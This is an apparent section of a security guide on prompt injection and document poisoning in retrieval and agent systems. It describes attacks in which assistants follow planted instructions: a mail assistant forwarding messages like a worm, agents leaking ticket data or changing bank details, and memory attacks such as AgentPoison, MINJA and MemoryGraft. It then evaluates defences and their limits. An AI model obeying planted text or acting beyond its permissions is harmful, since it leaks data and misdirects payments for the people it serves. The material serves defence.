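None of these accounts reports an attack on a real organisation. In August 2026, the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) updated its list of the ten main risks of language-model applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because firms work hard to prevent it. The number of recorded incidents may also be low because some attacks go unnoticed. PromptArmor found that a user who returned to the chat saw no sign of the theft.

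New flaws keep appearing after each repair. On August 20, 2026, Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) described another attack on Copilot and a similar one on Grok, xAI's assistant. The attack on Grok still worked that day, although xAI had known about it since June.

### When the assistant can act

An assistant that can send emails or edit records can leak data without a hidden image. In one demonstration by Greshake and colleagues, a mail assistant based on GPT-4 read a message with planted instructions, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the message to them. Any assistant that read the forwarded copy could do the same, so the text could spread like a computer worm. The researchers ran this on a mock system with prepared emails, not a real mail service.

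Some harmful actions require neither access to private text nor a way to send it out. If the example firm lets its assistant update supplier records, a planted instruction could change Norbury's bank details, and the firm's next payment to Norbury would go to the attacker. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could directly use every tool the model can operate. OWASP has similar concerns. On its list, "excessive agency", which includes giving a model more permissions than it needs, rose from sixth place to third.

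Data can also leak through an ordinary part of the assistant's job. In a case Willison discusses, an outsider submits a support ticket with planted instructions. When an employee asks an assistant to process the ticket, the assistant follows the instructions with the employee's access rights and writes internal data into the ticket, which the outsider can read because they submitted it. Blocking images and unknown websites would not prevent this.

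Agentic search adds to the risk because each search may bring in new text. *SoK: Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2026) describes every retrieval step as another opportunity for an injection. An instruction found in the first search can also change what the model searches for later.

### Instructions that stay in memory

Some assistants store notes about earlier conversations and retrieve them later, much as a RAG system retrieves chunks. Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that such notes can preserve an attack. Their test assistant read a planted but harmless instruction to talk like a pirate, and saved part of it. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes on the last conversation. It then followed the instruction again.

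*AgentPoison* (2024) planted records in the memory or document collection of three kinds of agent (systems that use a model to plan and carry out tasks). Like the Phantom attack, it uses a trigger, but its software adjusts the trigger phrase so that any question containing it gets an embedding close to those of the planted records and far from those of ordinary questions. The attacker doesn't need to train the agent's model but must be able to add records.

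Later attacks work through an agent's memory. MINJA (2025) needs only an ordinary user account on an agent whose memory several people share. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent to store misleading records, which it later retrieves for other users. MemoryGraft plants records of the agent's own supposed past successes. The agent imitates them when it gets a similar task, so the records need not look like orders.

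Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, tested what happens after an agent reads a single planted instruction. They built 155 series of tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, and added the instruction once, to something the agent read during an early task. The attacker did nothing after that. Each new task began with an empty context window except for the user's request and whatever the memory system retrieved. For one series, the share of later tasks affected is

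(1 / (T − t₀)) × Σ zₜ, summed over the tasks after t₀

Here T is the total number of tasks, t₀ is the task where the agent read the instruction, and zₜ is 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's aim in task t and 0 otherwise. If the agent read the instruction in task 5 of 20 and obeyed it in six later tasks, the share is 6/15, or 40%. The usual attack success rate covers only the task where the instruction appears, so it would count none of those six.

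All five memory systems tested were susceptible, though the effects varied considerably. When Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues had a language model tailor the instruction to each memory system, attack success rose by about 2% to 31%. These tests used recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, so the problem is not confined to the older models in BIPIA.

In the researchers' example, an email claims that the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might store the claim as the user's preference and forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its context window.

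Deleting the email would not undo this. The original note can remain in memory, and the agent can write new notes that repeat the instruction, for example when it records that it forwarded an invoice. Some memory systems rewrite and merge their notes, so a search for the email's exact words may find nothing. The firm would have to trace which notes came from the email, which is possible only if the system recorded their origin.

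Memory also makes the three conditions for a leak harder to check. The example firm's assistant could read an outsider's email on Monday, in a conversation with no private documents, and open a contract on Friday, in a conversation with no emails. Each conversation looks safe on its own, but a note saved on Monday can carry the outsider's instruction into Friday's prompt, where it looks like the employee's own preference.

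## How well do defences against planted documents and hidden instructions work?

In published tests, the best defences cut the success rate of planted documents from over 90% to about 10% or less. Most of those tests used public facts that several passages confirmed or that the model already knew. A private collection may state a fact only once, which leaves a defence little to compare a false passage with. Defences against hidden instructions have a worse record, because attackers who knew how the defences worked usually got past them. Checking what enters the collection and limiting what the system can do are more dependable.

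Researchers have done little work on defending the document collection. Xu and colleagues found that 42 of 64 attack studies begin by planting material in the collection, but only 4 of 56 defence studies focus on protecting it. Of the other defence studies, 12 filter what the retriever finds, 21 act once the passages have reached the model, and 19 deal with access and confidentiality. Mu and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the research they charted, with poisoning attacks making up 28.4% and general defence frameworks 14.9%.

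### Checking documents before indexing them

The example firm can hold new documents in a folder until someone who knows the subject approves them, such as the payroll clerk for anything about expenses. Checking ten documents a week at five minutes each would take 50 minutes.

Approval covers only the version the clerk read, so an employee could get a harmless page approved and then edit it. To prevent this, software can store a hash of each approved file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. If the hash no longer matches, the software leaves the new version out of the index until someone approves it.

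The firm can also record who wrote each document, who approved it and when. The software can then use this provenance record to label a passage "signed policy" or "employee's notes", both in the prompt and next to the answer. The record shows where a document came from but doesn't establish that it is true. Xu and colleagues list two more elaborate schemes. D-RAG spreads provenance and access control over several parties, and Proof-Carrying Answers uses cryptography to link an answer to its evidence. A firm with one index and a few approvers has little need for either.

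If a false document gets in anyway, the firm can use a method such as RAG-Forensics to find out which one caused a bad answer. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG-Forensics as using a language model to judge the retrieved passages and filter out suspicious ones over several rounds of retrieval. One round may not be enough, because the next-ranked passage that replaces a planted one may also be planted.

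The firm can do something similar by hand if it has recorded which five chunks the system retrieved. It asks the question five times, with a different one of the chunks in the prompt each time, and sees which chunks produce "60 days". Leaving out one chunk at a time is less reliable because, if two chunks are planted, the system may still answer "60 days" when either one is missing, so neither appears to be the cause. Both methods depend on someone noticing the bad answer.

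### Why filters miss well-written text

Some filters look for text that seems unnatural. A common measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(L / N)

L is the same loss that training reduces, and N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is low when a model can easily predict each token and high when it can't. Some attacks use software to adjust a text token by token until it ranks high, which can produce gibberish with such high perplexity that a filter can easily catch it.

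A fluent false document is much harder to catch, because the filter measures how predictable the wording is, and a false statement can be as predictable as a true one. Suppose a model gives "30" a probability of 0.2 in a sentence about the expenses deadline, and "60" a probability of 0.05. Changing 30 to 60 adds ln(0.2/0.05) = 1.39 to the total loss. In a chunk of 300 tokens, that raises perplexity by only about 0.5%, far less than the ordinary difference between two genuine documents.

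Shafran and colleagues, who introduced the jamming attack, reported that clean and planted texts had clearly different perplexities. However, in *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found considerable overlap. Some planted texts had a high perplexity, but many were in the normal range.

A stricter threshold would catch more planted documents but would block more honest ones. If a filter wrongly flags 5% of genuine chunks, it flags about 100 of the example firm's 2,000, and someone has to read them all to find one planted chunk. Xu and colleagues note that recent attacks increasingly use text that is fluent, easy to retrieve and similar to the rest of the collection, while many defences still look for anomalies. They recommend relying more on where a text came from, how it behaves across many questions, and whether it changes the answer.

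### Comparing the retrieved passages

TrustRAG looks for retrieved passages that are too similar. An attacker who plants five texts for one question often generates them in the same way, so their embeddings are close together. TrustRAG sorts the retrieved passages into two clusters by their embeddings, then checks how many words the passages in each cluster share. It removes a cluster if the embeddings are close together and the passages share many words.

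The model then generates text about the question from its training alone and compares this with the remaining passages. It groups the statements that agree, discards conflicting or irrelevant ones, and bases its answer on either the passages or its training. The table gives the success rate of PoisonedRAG against Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, with five passages retrieved.

| Planted passages | No defence | Clustering only | Clustering and the model's knowledge |
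|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering works well against several similar texts, but half of the attacks still succeed when there is only one, because a single text has no near-copies for clustering to detect. In that case, most of the protection comes from the model's own knowledge. With five planted passages, the complete system still answered 83% of the questions correctly. None of the retrieved passages was genuine, so those answers must have come mainly from what the model had learned in training. Llama 3.1 8B could answer 70% of the questions with no documents.

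The model has no such knowledge of the example firm's travel deadline. Tan and colleagues likewise criticise TrustRAG and similar methods for becoming less effective when the model knows too little to recognise a false passage. The results for clustering alone are therefore a better guide for the firm's private facts. Clustering could also remove genuine passages if the firm repeats a standard paragraph in several documents. The full method takes about twice as long as ordinary retrieval.

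Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, look for contradictions instead of similarity. Their system works in four steps:

1. The language model answers the question separately from each passage. The software drops passages for which the reply is "I don't know".
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and estimates the probability that they contradict each other. The software marks a conflict if this is at least 50%.
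3. The software finds the largest set of passages with no conflicts among them. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
4. The language model answers the question again, using the full text of the passages in that set.

In one example, two of five retrieved passages are planted. Passages 1, 2 and 3 are consistent with one another, and so are 1, 2 and 5. The software picks the set with passage 3 because passage 3 ranks above passage 5. Five passages form only 10 pairs to compare. Even with 20 passages, an ordinary computer can check all roughly one million possible sets in milliseconds.

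Shen and colleagues proved that the chance of excluding every planted passage approaches 100% as the number of passages grows, if at most a fifth are planted and the smaller model makes few mistakes. That model is right about 91% of the time on ordinary pairs of sentences and 70% on a deliberately difficult test. If it made no mistakes, the method would exclude all planted passages as long as they were a minority.

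The preference for high-ranked passages makes sense for web search because search companies have spent more than two decades making it hard for manipulated pages to reach the top. The example firm's retriever has no such protection, so a text written to match a question may well rank first. But ReliabilityRAG can also use other measures of reliability, so the firm could rank signed policies above employees' notes. If one planted note then contradicted the travel policy, ReliabilityRAG would break the tie in favour of the policy. If two planted notes agreed with each other, they would form a larger set, and ReliabilityRAG would choose them over the policy.

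Tan and colleagues' own defence, PRA-RAG, uses the geometry of embeddings. It forms every possible group of n passages from the K retrieved, then looks for the smallest region of the embedding space that contains more than half of these groups. The group at the centre provides the input for the answer. With ε planted passages, most groups are entirely honest if

C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. Five passages make ten pairs. One planted passage leaves six honest pairs, which is a majority, but two planted passages leave only three.

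On MS MARCO, with 20% of the retrieved passages planted, PRA-RAG reduced attack success to 1% with 71% accuracy. The accompanying proof shows that planted passages can move the combined embedding only so far, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. At the example firm, the software might also discard the travel policy as unusual if the other four chunks don't mention the deadline.

### A vote that comes with a guarantee

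In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately. A planted passage can therefore affect only the answer based on it. For a multiple-choice question, the software picks the most common answer.

Suppose the example firm states its travel deadline in many documents, so that all five retrieved passages give it as "30 days". Each planted passage gives it as "60 days" and replaces one of the genuine passages.

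| Planted passages | Votes for "30 days" | Votes for "60 days" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 30 days |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 30 days |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 30 days |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 60 days |

The software can work out in advance whether an answer is safe. Let v₁ be the number of honest votes for the leading answer, v₂ the number for the runner-up, and k′ the number of planted passages. The leading answer is certain to win if

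v₁ − v₂ > k′

Here v₁ and v₂ count only the honest passages that remain after the planted ones have pushed out the lowest-ranked. The attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up and can't change the votes from honest passages. The top answer's lead among honest passages is 4 with one planted passage and 3 with two, so it survives in both cases. With three planted passages, the lead is only 2, and the attacker wins.

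The example firm states the deadline in only one chunk. The other four produce "I don't know", so one planted passage ties the vote at 1 to 1 and two win it. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, arguing that even a person couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone unless the useful honest ones outnumber the planted ones.

Counting votes is harder for open questions, because "30 days" and "within a month of the journey" mean nearly the same thing. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts keywords. It extracts the important words from each reply and counts each word once per reply, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a word. It keeps words whose count reaches a threshold, then asks the model to answer the question from those words without the passages. The threshold is

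min(0.2 × n, 3)

where n is the number of replies other than "I don't know". If all ten passages produce an answer, the threshold is 2, and a word that appears only in a planted passage disappears. If only four do, it is 0.8 and the planted word survives. This again leaves a fact that few documents mention with less protection. A second version combines the model's probabilities for each next token instead of counting words, and it works better for longer answers.

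A certificate for a test question means that the answer will be correct whatever the planted passage contains, even if the attacker knows the question, the model and every detail of the defence. To certify an open question, the software has to check every answer an attacker could cause by adding or withholding votes. If too many words are close to the threshold, there are too many combinations to check, and the question counts as uncertified.

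Xiang and colleagues tested two models with 7 billion weights on 100 questions per dataset. The models received ten passages from Google Search, and the guarantee allows for one planted passage.

| Questions | Correct without an attack | Certified correct |
|---|---|---|
| News, multiple choice | 78% to 81% | 69% to 71% |
| News, open answer | 61% to 71% | 31% to 38% |
| Natural Questions, open answer | 53% to 62% | 26% to 36% |

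Under two attacks on the open news questions, the models answered 56% to 72% correctly, and the attacker's answer appeared at most 15% of the time. A cleverer attack might do more damage, but it could not reduce accuracy on those questions below the certified minimum of 31% to 38%.

The certificate covers only the agreed number of planted passages. When Xiang and colleagues allowed for five planted passages out of ten, certified accuracy fell to zero. The software also can't issue a certificate for an employee's question, because it would need the correct answer to do so. The firm would learn how well the method protects a set of test questions, but it would get no warning when a particular answer was unsafe.

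Xiang and colleagues found RobustRAG 1.16 to 3.65 times slower than ordinary retrieval. Zhou and colleagues measured its keyword version at 11 to 12 times slower, perhaps because their software made the 11 calls to the model one after another. The example firm's token use would rise only modestly, from 1,600 for its usual prompt to about 2,100 for five prompts of about 400 tokens and a short final one.

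Isolation also lowers accuracy. Shen and colleagues compared several defences using GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, with a planted instruction in one passage out of ten. These are the shares of correct answers.

| Method | No attack | Planted at rank 1 | Planted at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

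ReliabilityRAG loses less because the model has the full passages when it generates its final answer, while in RobustRAG's keyword version it has only a list of words. Neither suits a question whose answer is split between documents, such as the one about a hotel after a cancelled train. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones but did not test this.

### Detecting instructions and training models to ignore them

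Voting also limits the effect of hidden instructions, since an instruction in one passage controls only one answer. But it doesn't prevent other harm. If the model can send emails while it reads a single passage, it may send one before the software counts the votes. The isolated calls should therefore have no access to tools.

A detector checks each passage for instructions before the main model receives it. Xu and colleagues give InstructDetector as an example. Detectors can block crude attempts but may miss a command worded as an ordinary request, as Microsoft's filter did with the EchoLeak email. Simpler software can remove invisible characters and text that a page's code marks as hidden. Removing this text is safer than trying to recognise whether it is malicious, because the firm rarely needs words that no reader can see.

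Telling the model to ignore instructions in documents is the easiest defence, but a weak one. In Guo and Wei's test, models followed about a quarter of the hidden instructions even though their prompts told them not to. DINUM, the French government's digital directorate, set a rule for the state's own software developers in its *Doctrine IA n°2* (December 3, 2026) that security must never rest solely on instructions given to the AI.

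Training can make a model more likely to follow the user's request instead of a planted instruction. *SecAlign* (2024) describes training a model on prompts that contain a planted instruction, each paired with one reply that carries out the user's request and one that obeys the planted text. Training raises the probability of the first reply and lowers that of the second. The method reduced the success rates of several kinds of injection to below 10%.

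The number of attempts greatly affects such results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a safety report from November 2025, gives how often at least one attempt worked in a test by the security firm Gray Swan that used only strong attacks.

| Model, with extended reasoning | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
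| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

All three companies have released several newer models since, so these rates are out of date, but they still show how repetition raises the risk. If each attempt on Claude had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The actual figure of 63% means that some targets withstood every attempt while others failed after only a few. An outsider can email the example firm many times with little effort, so the figure for a single attempt understates the risk.

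Published results for defences are often too optimistic because researchers tested the defences against attacks designed for unprotected systems. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that make a model break its own rules). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

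Xu and colleagues found that few defences against planted documents had been tested against an attacker who knew how they worked. They name RobustRAG, whose certificate covers such attackers by design, as a notable exception. When Zhou and colleagues gave the planted texts more varied wording and logic, attacks on TrustRAG succeeded only 1% to 9% of the time, but that is a much milder test than an attack built to defeat it.

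### Restricting what the system can do

Another approach is to prevent serious harm even when planted text fools the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six patterns that make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger any action with serious consequences once an agent has read it. In one, the agent decides on a fixed list of actions before it reads any documents. In another, a separate model reads each document and can return only a restricted answer, such as a number or "yes".

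*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, which goes further. Suppose an employee of the example firm writes, "Send Norbury the delivery dates from our latest contract." One model sees only this request and writes a short program that finds the contract, extracts the dates, looks up Norbury's address and sends the email. A second model reads the contract and returns the dates, but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

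If someone plants an instruction in the contract to send the text to another address, it never reaches the model that wrote the program. It does reach the model without tools, but that model can't send anything. If the address itself came from an outsider's email, the software has a record of its source and can block the message or check with the employee. The protection comes from ordinary program rules, so it doesn't depend on either model detecting an attack.

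On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. It also used almost three times as many tokens as the unprotected system. CaMeL needs someone to write the rules about which data may go where. Employees who receive too many requests for confirmation may also start approving them without reading them.

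CaMeL controls actions, but it can't detect false information in a document. If the contract contains a false delivery date, the program will send that date to Norbury. A firm therefore also needs the checks on its collection.

The example firm's assistant can get much of this protection from a simpler design. If it only answers questions, it needs no tools for sending messages or changing records. Its chat window can show plain text and link only to the firm's own documents. With these limits, the assistant has no way to send private text outside the firm. If the firm later wants it to send emails, the software can require an employee to approve the recipient and the exact text.

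### Official advice and measures for a small firm

The most relevant official guidance is *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, a guide specifically about retrieval that France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published on November 17, 2026. It covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, as well as the risks of accessing, selecting and using external sources. ANSSI warns that attackers are already using some of the published attacks on these systems. Microsoft, by contrast, reported no malicious use of the EchoLeak or SearchLeak flaws.

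Campus Cyber's *Guide d'implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2026) explains how to apply ANSSI's general guide to generative AI, which it dates to April 29, 2024. Campus Cyber's guide leaves out agents, which ANSSI covers separately in *Sécuriser un système IA agentique*, published on October 30, 2026. Both newer guides are relevant to a firm whose assistant searches documents and takes actions.

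OWASP's 2026 list has similar priorities, ranking prompt injection first and excessive agency third. Its 2025 edition already advised developers to limit a model's privileges, require human approval for risky actions and mark external content as untrusted. For retrieval systems, it recommended accepting data only from verified sources and regularly checking the collection for hidden text and poisoning. These are ordinary security practices, and *Securing RAG* (2025) also combines retrieval-specific measures with existing industry standards. Research has focused much more on filters and voting than on these practices.

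DINUM's rules for AI that writes software would also suit a document assistant. They require human approval of each change, an isolated environment for agents to run in, and logs that agents can't alter. They also treat code written with AI as if it came from an outside contributor. The example firm could treat any document an employee wrote with the assistant's help the same way, and check it before indexing it. This would stop a false deadline from returning to the collection under an honest author's name.

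The firm can apply these measures with ordinary software settings and some staff time:

| Measure | What it helps prevent | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each document and store its hash | False documents from outsiders, unapproved edits | A falsehood the approver doesn't notice |
| Remove hidden text and invisible characters | Instructions that readers can't see | Instructions in plain view |
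| Answer policy questions only from signed policies | False deadlines in notes and emails | An outdated or forged policy |
| Show plain text and link only to internal documents | Leaks through images and web addresses | False or slanted answers |
| Ask an employee to confirm each action | Emails and changes nobody requested | A hurried employee who confirms everything |
| Record which chunks each answer used | Repeated errors from the same document | A false answer nobody reports |

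Answering only from signed policies is particularly useful because it doesn't rely on a majority. The software filters by document type before it ranks the chunks, much as it filters by permission. A planted "60 days" note then can't enter the prompt for a question about expenses, however closely it matches the question's wording and however many copies exist. Either the software has to recognise which questions are about policy, or the employee can choose "policies" from a menu.

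RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG require more programming, and they help most with facts that appear in several documents. For important questions, a firm could use a simpler version of the same idea by instructing the model to report any disagreement between passages, with the source and date of each, and letting the employee decide which to trust. This needs no new software, but it works only if the genuine passage is in the prompt.

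The firm can test its settings on a copy of the system. It can add several false but harmless documents, such as a note with a wrong deadline, and a page with an instruction for the assistant to include an unusual word in its answer. If none of 30 attempts works, the success rate for attacks of that kind could still be almost 10%, and a determined attacker would try other kinds. If even a few succeed, the firm has found a weakness it should fix before giving the assistant access to its mailbox.
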